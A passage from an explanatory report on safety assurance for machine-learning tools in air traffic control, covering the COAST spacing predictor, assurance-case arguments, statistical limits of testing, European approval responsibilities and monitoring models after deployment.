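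Krastev also assumes that incorrect predictions cannot occur for several different flights in a row, because testing during development would have exposed any design fault that caused them. An unknown aircraft type could break this assumption. The network would make a similar mistake on every flight of that type, and tests on known types would not have revealed the problem.

The safety case also names some unrecorded conditions that affect the climb and that the system cannot predict accurately: the actual take-off weight, the crew's chosen speed and the controllers' instructions. It therefore requires only that the network improve accuracy "in general", and leaves any gain to be proven by an evaluation in operation.

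The table meant to hold evidence that the developers had met the requirements was still empty in February 2021, pending a decision to put the model into service. EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* lists flight prediction among the Network Manager's uses of AI, but EUROCONTROL does not appear to have published any results for unknown airports or aircraft types.

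## Turning test results into a safety argument and keeping it valid

The safety case for the climb-and-descent predictor had requirements but no evidence yet. The tests described so far have produced plenty of results for the invented airport, but someone still has to explain why a 2% error rate, 20 retrainings and a made-up type code mean that aircraft will land safely.

Such an explanation usually takes the form of an assurance case. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe this in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* as a structured argument that links a top-level claim to evidence through smaller claims, with the assumptions written down. The British aviation regulator recommends assurance cases for safety requirements.

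### An argument for the invented airport

The top claim is that an approach is no more dangerous with the tool in service than under the old distance rule. Six sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower on the marker is as well separated as followers were before | Time gaps recorded under the distance rule in low wind | Controllers keep leaving some extra distance | With a marker to aim at, they stop leaving it |
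| Where the tool uses the models, at most 2% of cases in each listed group are errors | Error counts on the coverage set and the final test set | The records are correct, and future flights resemble them | A clock fault has shifted every recorded landing time |
| Small changes in data or inputs barely move the marker | Retraining, border tests, proofs for the linear models | The tested changes are as large as real ones | One turboprop type changes strategy in four of 20 retrainings |
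| Everywhere else, the tool switches to a calculation that leaves enough room | Made-up type codes, withheld types | No new type is faster than the fastest known one | A faster type arrives, or ice speeds up a known one |
| Controllers and crews catch many of the remaining errors | Simulator sessions with deliberately wrong markers | Controllers are as alert in service as in the simulator | A wrong marker looks normal, and the alerts depend on it |
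| The other five claims stay true | Regular checks on landed flights | The checks include every approach | Aircraft that went around are missing from the data |

The objection in the first row is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with machine learning. Without the chevron, controllers tend to leave extra room because they cannot judge the distance exactly. If trusting the chevron leads them to cut the average extra gap from 0.4 miles to 0.1 miles, many more of the 2% of errors will become real cases of reduced separation.

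Two of these objections have already come true at the invented airport, so the argument has to change. The developers can withdraw coverage for the turboprop that kept switching strategy. For ice, they can add a procedure, such as extra spacing behind the leader when a turboprop crew reports icing. Both changes slightly reduce the number of landings. If the airport does neither, it has to narrow the top claim to exclude those flights.

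Each piece of evidence also needs a pass criterion. In EASA's list of requirements for COAST, the machine-learning distances must be statistically "in line" with those of a physics-based model, but a note adds that the real criteria still need to be defined. Until someone sets a numerical threshold, a developer can declare almost any result a pass.

### From a wrong number to an accident

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) point out in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that the safety of an AI component is not intrinsic to it, but depends on how it interacts with other systems, people, procedures and conditions.

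The tool shows 4.8 miles for the pair that must land 122 seconds apart. The follower's crew adds speed because of gusts and averages 150 knots over the ground, so the pair needs 5.08 miles. A follower exactly on the marker would land after 115 seconds, seven seconds too early. That is a prediction error, but several more things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt:

1. The controller leaves too little extra distance. With another 0.3 miles, the follower would land after 122 seconds and nothing would be wrong.
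2. Neither the controller nor an alert notices the follower catching up in time to slow it down.
3. The leader's wake is still strong and lies in the follower's path. Most wakes sink or drift away.
4. The crew fails to recover from the roll or to break off the landing and climb away, which pilots call a go-around.

At 200,000 arrivals a year, a 2% error rate would mean 4,000 errors if every following aircraft were on its marker. If the extra distance is too small in a quarter of these cases, 1,000 remain. If controllers correct half of those, 500 remain. If one in 100 of those meets a strong wake, there are five encounters a year, and if one encounter in 1,000 ends in an accident, the airport would average one such accident every 200 years.

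All these fractions are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true. In smooth air with little crosswind, wakes last longer and stay near the approach path. If most of the tool's errors occurred on such days, one error in ten might coincide with a strong wake instead of one in 100. The airport would then expect an accident every 20 years, even if the developers had met the 2% target exactly.

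### How far the controller is a safeguard

A go-around is most effective at preventing a runway collision. The tower controller can see whether the leading aircraft has left the runway, and normally withholds the next aircraft's landing clearance until it has. If the tool underestimates the leader's runway occupancy time, the following aircraft usually has to go around, which takes extra time and fuel and puts it back into the traffic.

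Controllers are also a good safeguard for the radar minimum, because it is a fixed distance that they know and can measure on the screen. They are a much weaker safeguard for wake separation, because they cannot see the wake or independently check the FTD.

Controllers have no familiar equivalent to the ITD, but they can partly check it against the FTD. Suppose the tool shows a correct FTD of 4.8 miles but an ITD of 5.2 miles, when the ITD should be 5.6. The controller spaces the aircraft 5.2 miles apart. The leader then slows to 135 knots while the follower stays at 160, and after about 58 seconds the gap has shrunk to 4.8 miles. The leader still has nearly a minute to fly, so the gap will fall below the FTD. The controller sees the follower reach the FTD chevron too early, about seven miles from the runway, and can still slow the follower down or send it around.

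Controllers can't detect that the final target distance (FTD) is too short by watching how the pair closes up, because the initial target distance (ITD) is then also too short and the aircraft close up as controllers expect from the display. A safety argument can therefore give controllers some credit for catching an ITD error, but very little for catching an FTD error in a wake-limited pair.

EASA considers systems that could create overreliance unacceptable in aviation. It distinguishes overreliance from acceptable reliance by whether the user can oversee the system. Yet it also says that controllers have to rely on the ITD. Training can improve their oversight, and simulator sessions can measure it. If the airport inserts 59 wrong markers into realistic traffic and controllers catch them all, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is just under 5%. The sessions need to test FTD and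 ITD errors separately and include many controllers, because the airport would learn little about the rest from 59 trials with the same two people.

### Why testing cannot confirm a very low accident rate

One accident in 200 years is one in 40 million arrivals. With no accidents in n independent arrivals, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 40 million would take 120 million arrivals without an accident, or 600 years of traffic at this airport.

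Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, which no feasible test can establish at such low rates, and the chain of fractions above has the same weakness.

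Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If every accident rate seems equally likely at the start, then after n arrivals without an accident, the probability that the next m will also be free of accidents is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

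For m = n, this is about one half, so ten years without an accident would justify only even odds of another ten without one. Anyone more confident than that has other reasons, and a safety case should state them.

Later Bayesian work tries to make those reasons usable. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo ask experts for just one prior number, the probability θ that the system has no relevant fault at all. They then assume the worst about the remaining 1 − θ. After n uses without a failure, the probability of failure on the next use is at most the largest value, over all p between 0 and 1, of

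(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / ( θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

With θ = 0.9 and a million arrivals (five years of traffic) without an accident, the result is about one in 25 million. Assuming at the start that every rate is equally likely gives one in a million. The prior belief improves the figure by a factor of 25, so most of the argument depends on whether the 90% is justified.

It is hard to argue that a spacing tool that errs in 2% of cases by design has no relevant fault. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a weaker belief about self-driving cars, that the failure rate probably meets a stated goal. The airport could support such a belief with the fixed limits on the display and decades of experience with the old distances. It would still need to justify its confidence in the controllers.

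TBS-ORD avoids part of the problem by using proxies, which are events that precede accidents and happen more often. EASA's summary of the safety criteria includes pairs of aircraft that are too close without anyone managing the problem, and imminent losses of separation. The airport can count at least the more frequent of these events before and after the change, so tests can show that they have not become more common. It is still an assumption that accidents follow the same pattern, and it would be wrong if the tool produced fewer small shortfalls but more large ones.

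### Who has to accept the argument in Europe

EUROCONTROL trains the models but does not approve the tool. EASA describes a chain of responsibility with several further steps.

First, an equipment maker has to endorse the COAST software and build it into its product. Regulation 2023/1769 sets out how organisations that design or produce air traffic equipment get approved. Regulation 2023/1768 covers the equipment itself, which needs a certificate, a declaration or a statement of compliance, depending on its function. Equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA, so a spacing tool would probably need one.

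Next, the air navigation service provider assesses the change to its whole operation, including people and procedures. Under Regulation 2017/373, this local safety assessment must compare the risks with the safety criteria, allow for uncertainty, and specify how the provider will monitor the service afterwards. The provider notifies its competent authority, usually the national one, which decides whether to review the change. If the authority reviews it, the provider needs approval before starting operations. A supplier that does not control traffic, such as a weather service, makes a narrower "safety support assessment" to show that its service behaves as specified, and only as specified, in the stated context.

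The model's weights differ from airport to airport, so it is important to agree who checks what. The equipment maker can show that its product runs any COAST model correctly, but only tests on local flights can show that a given airport's model predicts well. The weights will go unchecked if each party assumes that the other has checked them.

The provider, the system integrator and the authority also have to agree on a software assurance level, or SWAL, from 1 (the strictest) to 4. EUROCONTROL's generic assessment proposes level 3 for the spacing tool. EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component that contains level 1 or 2 items, so it would not accept the design if the local assessment concluded that controllers could not catch a wrong FTD and that the tool therefore needed level 2. This gives a provider that wants the tool an incentive to overstate how much its controllers would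 notice, so a regulator has good reason to ask for the simulator results.

### An American approach and a British one

In the United States, the FAA and NASA are considering a different way to organise such arguments, called the Overarching Properties. A product has to have three of them:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
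- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply them to a neural network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report that is not FAA policy. They invent a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate networks, which estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. DAL A is the strictest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

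Innocuity is the hard part, because nobody can identify which part of a neural network a given requirement does not need. Paul and colleagues therefore list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard, and require either the network's own requirements or downstream equipment to address each one. Downstream equipment must handle a wrong answer to an ordinary but previously unseen image, because the network cannot detect its own error. In their design, the flight management system announces a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

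This would miss an error that the three networks share. If they all learned from the same images, they could agree on the same wrong position and the system would give no warning. The example network's average squared error was about 3 to 4 on morning, afternoon and overcast images but almost 16 at night. EASA asks developers who rely on duplicate components to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated, and the runway system would need that check on night images.

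For COAST, Intent would cover the choice of the 2% target and the ODD, and Correctness would cover most of the tests. Innocuity would cover behaviour nobody asked for, such as a tiny buffer at 18 knots on a hot day. The downstream equipment would be the fixed display limits, followed by the controller, so the American framework again raises the question of how much a controller can catch. Paul and colleagues describe their method as mainly a design-time technique and leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability or detect its failures in use.

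The British example comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project has built a digital twin, a simulation fed with real data, of the airspace above 19,500 feet controlled from the London centre, where AI agents practise air traffic control. Keane and colleagues organise the twin's assurance case into four strands, covering the data, the virtual airspace, the trajectory predictor and the link to the AI agents. Eleven main claims support the goal that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses.

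Safety is not part of the goal, because the twin is a training ground and does not control real aircraft. Keane and colleagues do not claim to have reached the goal yet. Their case sets out the evidence they still need, and they acknowledge that pass marks are missing. The average predictions must at least beat those based on BADA. For the spread of predictions, they use no fixed threshold and start by checking whether the predicted and real distributions look similar. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the two distributions of time to the bottom of the descent differed by 31.8 seconds on a measure of how far one has to shift to match the other. It is hard to say whether that is good enough. COAST has an advantage here because its buffers have to meet a stated error rate.

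Keane and colleagues ask whether developers can assure the twin separately from the agents that use it, because the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone. COAST's developers face the same question about controllers, whose habits will change once they have the markers.

### A conflict detector that got worse at close range

*Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues, 2022) applies EASA's development process to another air traffic tool. The tool's model uses the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft to predict how close they will come. It also gives a warning if it predicts that they will pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other.

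The data came from 15 days of traffic in June 2019 in one high-altitude sector of Zurich's airspace. Real aircraft rarely come that close, so the researchers shifted flights in time to create more encounters. This produced 60,469 aircraft pairs and 2,841,803 snapshots, about 5% of which required a warning. The researchers could not include the weather. The model used gradient boosting, like COAST's buffer models.

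Overall, the warnings scored 0.99 for accuracy, for the share of real cases found and for the share of warnings that were right. The distance predictions were less impressive, with a typical error of 3.3 miles when the required separation is 5 miles.

The researchers also found that errors grew as two aircraft approached each other and were largest at the closest point. They had expected predictions to improve, since less remained uncertain. For 20.6% of the pairs, the warning switched on or off at least once during the encounter. Some predicted distances were negative, and in one plotted example the distance error jumped by up to 8 miles from one prediction to the next.

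The researchers could not fully explain this. Many of the snapshots at the closest point came from aircraft that were already flying apart when they entered the sector, which may partly explain it. The high scores may also overstate the model's performance, because the researchers shuffled individual snapshots between the training and validation sets. An encounter could contribute up to 900 snapshots, so the model could have been trained on one moment of an encounter and validated on the next.

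Pérez-Castán and colleagues also considered a stricter rule that alerts the controller only when the distance prediction and the warning agree. They conclude that this rule cuts missed and false alerts to 0.1%, because 99.9% of the alerts it issued were right. But that figure doesn't count the alerts it failed to issue. By their own figures, the rule missed 16% of the cases that called for a warning. Of those missed cases, 4.5% were actual conflicts, or about seven in every 1,000 cases that called for a warning.

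They mainly criticize EASA's process for not requiring the analysis over time that exposed the problem. The same gap could affect a spacing tool. COAST's published tests concern the distance for a pair of aircraft, but a controller watches the chevron for several minutes. If the tool recalculates the chevron's position with each new wind reading, the airport should replay whole approaches and record how often the chevron jumps and whether the errors grow in the last few miles.

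### After approval

In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue that certification of AI systems has to become a continuous process instead of a single event. They note that no standard method yet exists for matching certification objectives to the stages of development. De Petris and colleagues list an automated pipeline for training, testing and updating models among the advantages of AI, but their COAST framework does not cover live monitoring or learning during operation.

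EASA's objective SA-02 is to identify which data the operator will record, and SA-03 is to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. There is no detailed guidance on SA-03 for air traffic management yet, so the provider has to choose the numbers.

A spacing tool is unusually easy to monitor because the correct prediction is known after every landing. The airport can calculate whether a following aircraft exactly on the marker would have landed too early, even if the real one was farther back. It is harder to detect a small change in one group.

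Suppose an aircraft type with 2% of the airport's traffic has an error rate of exactly 2%, and its crews begin to fly one knot faster. This adds 0.034 miles to the distance they need in 122 seconds. If individual flights vary by 0.1 miles, the error rate rises to 4.3%. The type has about 333 landings a month, so the expected number of errors rises from about seven to 14. An alarm at 13 errors would go off by chance in about one month in 50, but would miss the change in one month out of three. The average difference between predicted and actual distance is much more sensitive, and would be three standard errors from its old value after about 78 flights, or one week.

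It is therefore useful to monitor the time-to-fly models and the buffers separately. De Petris and colleagues recommend keeping the two apart because this gives developers an intermediate point of control. A change in the average points to the time-to-fly models, and a wider spread around an unchanged average points to the buffers.

An aircraft that goes around because it is too close to the one ahead never crosses the runway threshold, so it has no recorded landing time. If the software drops such flights, the statistics omit the worst errors. The airport can instead estimate the missing time from the radar track up to the go-around.

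Changes in the data feeds can look like changes in the traffic. Paul and colleagues list sensor updates and recalibration among the causes of a mismatch between training and live data. Bluebird's researchers face this problem as they connect their twin to live traffic. Keane and colleagues note that their historical data can use weather reconstructed after the event, whereas a live system has only forecasts, so they need to measure how much this difference adds to the error. They also plan to compare live and historical records for the same period, and to raise a warning if live data arrives too late. Their predictor was trained on flights from July to September 2019, so winter conditions and newer procedures would need a separate check.

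When something changes, the airport does not always have to repeat every test. The following table is one reasonable scheme for the invented airport.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft type or airline | Confirm that the tool uses the conservative strategy | Unseen-value test now, coverage check once there are enough flights |
| One group's average error shifts | Withdraw coverage for that group and look for the cause | Coverage check and conservative buffer for the group |
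| New approach procedure or speed rule | Return to the distance rule for affected flights | All tests, using only flights made after the change |
| New radar software or weather source | Run the old and new feeds side by side | Landing-time check against a second source, sensor-noise tests, local test |
| Routine retraining with the same design | Keep the old model in service during testing | Pair-by-pair comparison with the old model, coverage, border and unseen-value tests, local test |
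| New input, algorithm or wider ODD | Treat it as a new tool | All tests and the local safety assessment |
| New computer, same model | Replay stored inputs on both machines | Comparison of outputs, including border cases |

The response to a new procedure is stricter than the others because the conservative strategy also depends on past speeds. If a new procedure made every aircraft fly the approach 10 knots faster, both the models and the conservative strategy would be wrong. The distance rule does not need a speed forecast. Switching from one separation rule to the other during a busy hour is also risky, and one of the nine safety criteria covers under-separation caused by such switches.

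Although retraining is routine, it requires thorough testing. The coverage functions are specific to one set of models, so each group that passed with the old models has to pass again with the new ones. The retraining experiments also showed that two models with equal error rates can fail on different flights. The airport could run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without showing the new model's markers, and examine every pair for which it would have placed the follower much closer than the old one did.

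When a model is replaced, even by a better one, some of the evidence built up for the old model no longer applies. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*. How much of the old system's record counts for the new one depends on how confident the assessors are that the replacement is no worse. The pair-by-pair comparison can support that confidence, but five years without an accident under the old model do not automatically count as evidence for the new one.

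The supply of new flights limits how often the airport can retrain the model. With 200,000 arrivals a year, collecting new coverage and test sets, 24,000 pairs in total, takes about six weeks. Replacing all 60,000 pairs takes more than three and a half months. A model that learned continuously from each landing would change before these tests could be finished. Keane and colleagues report that EASA and the FAA consider such learning incompatible with current certification.
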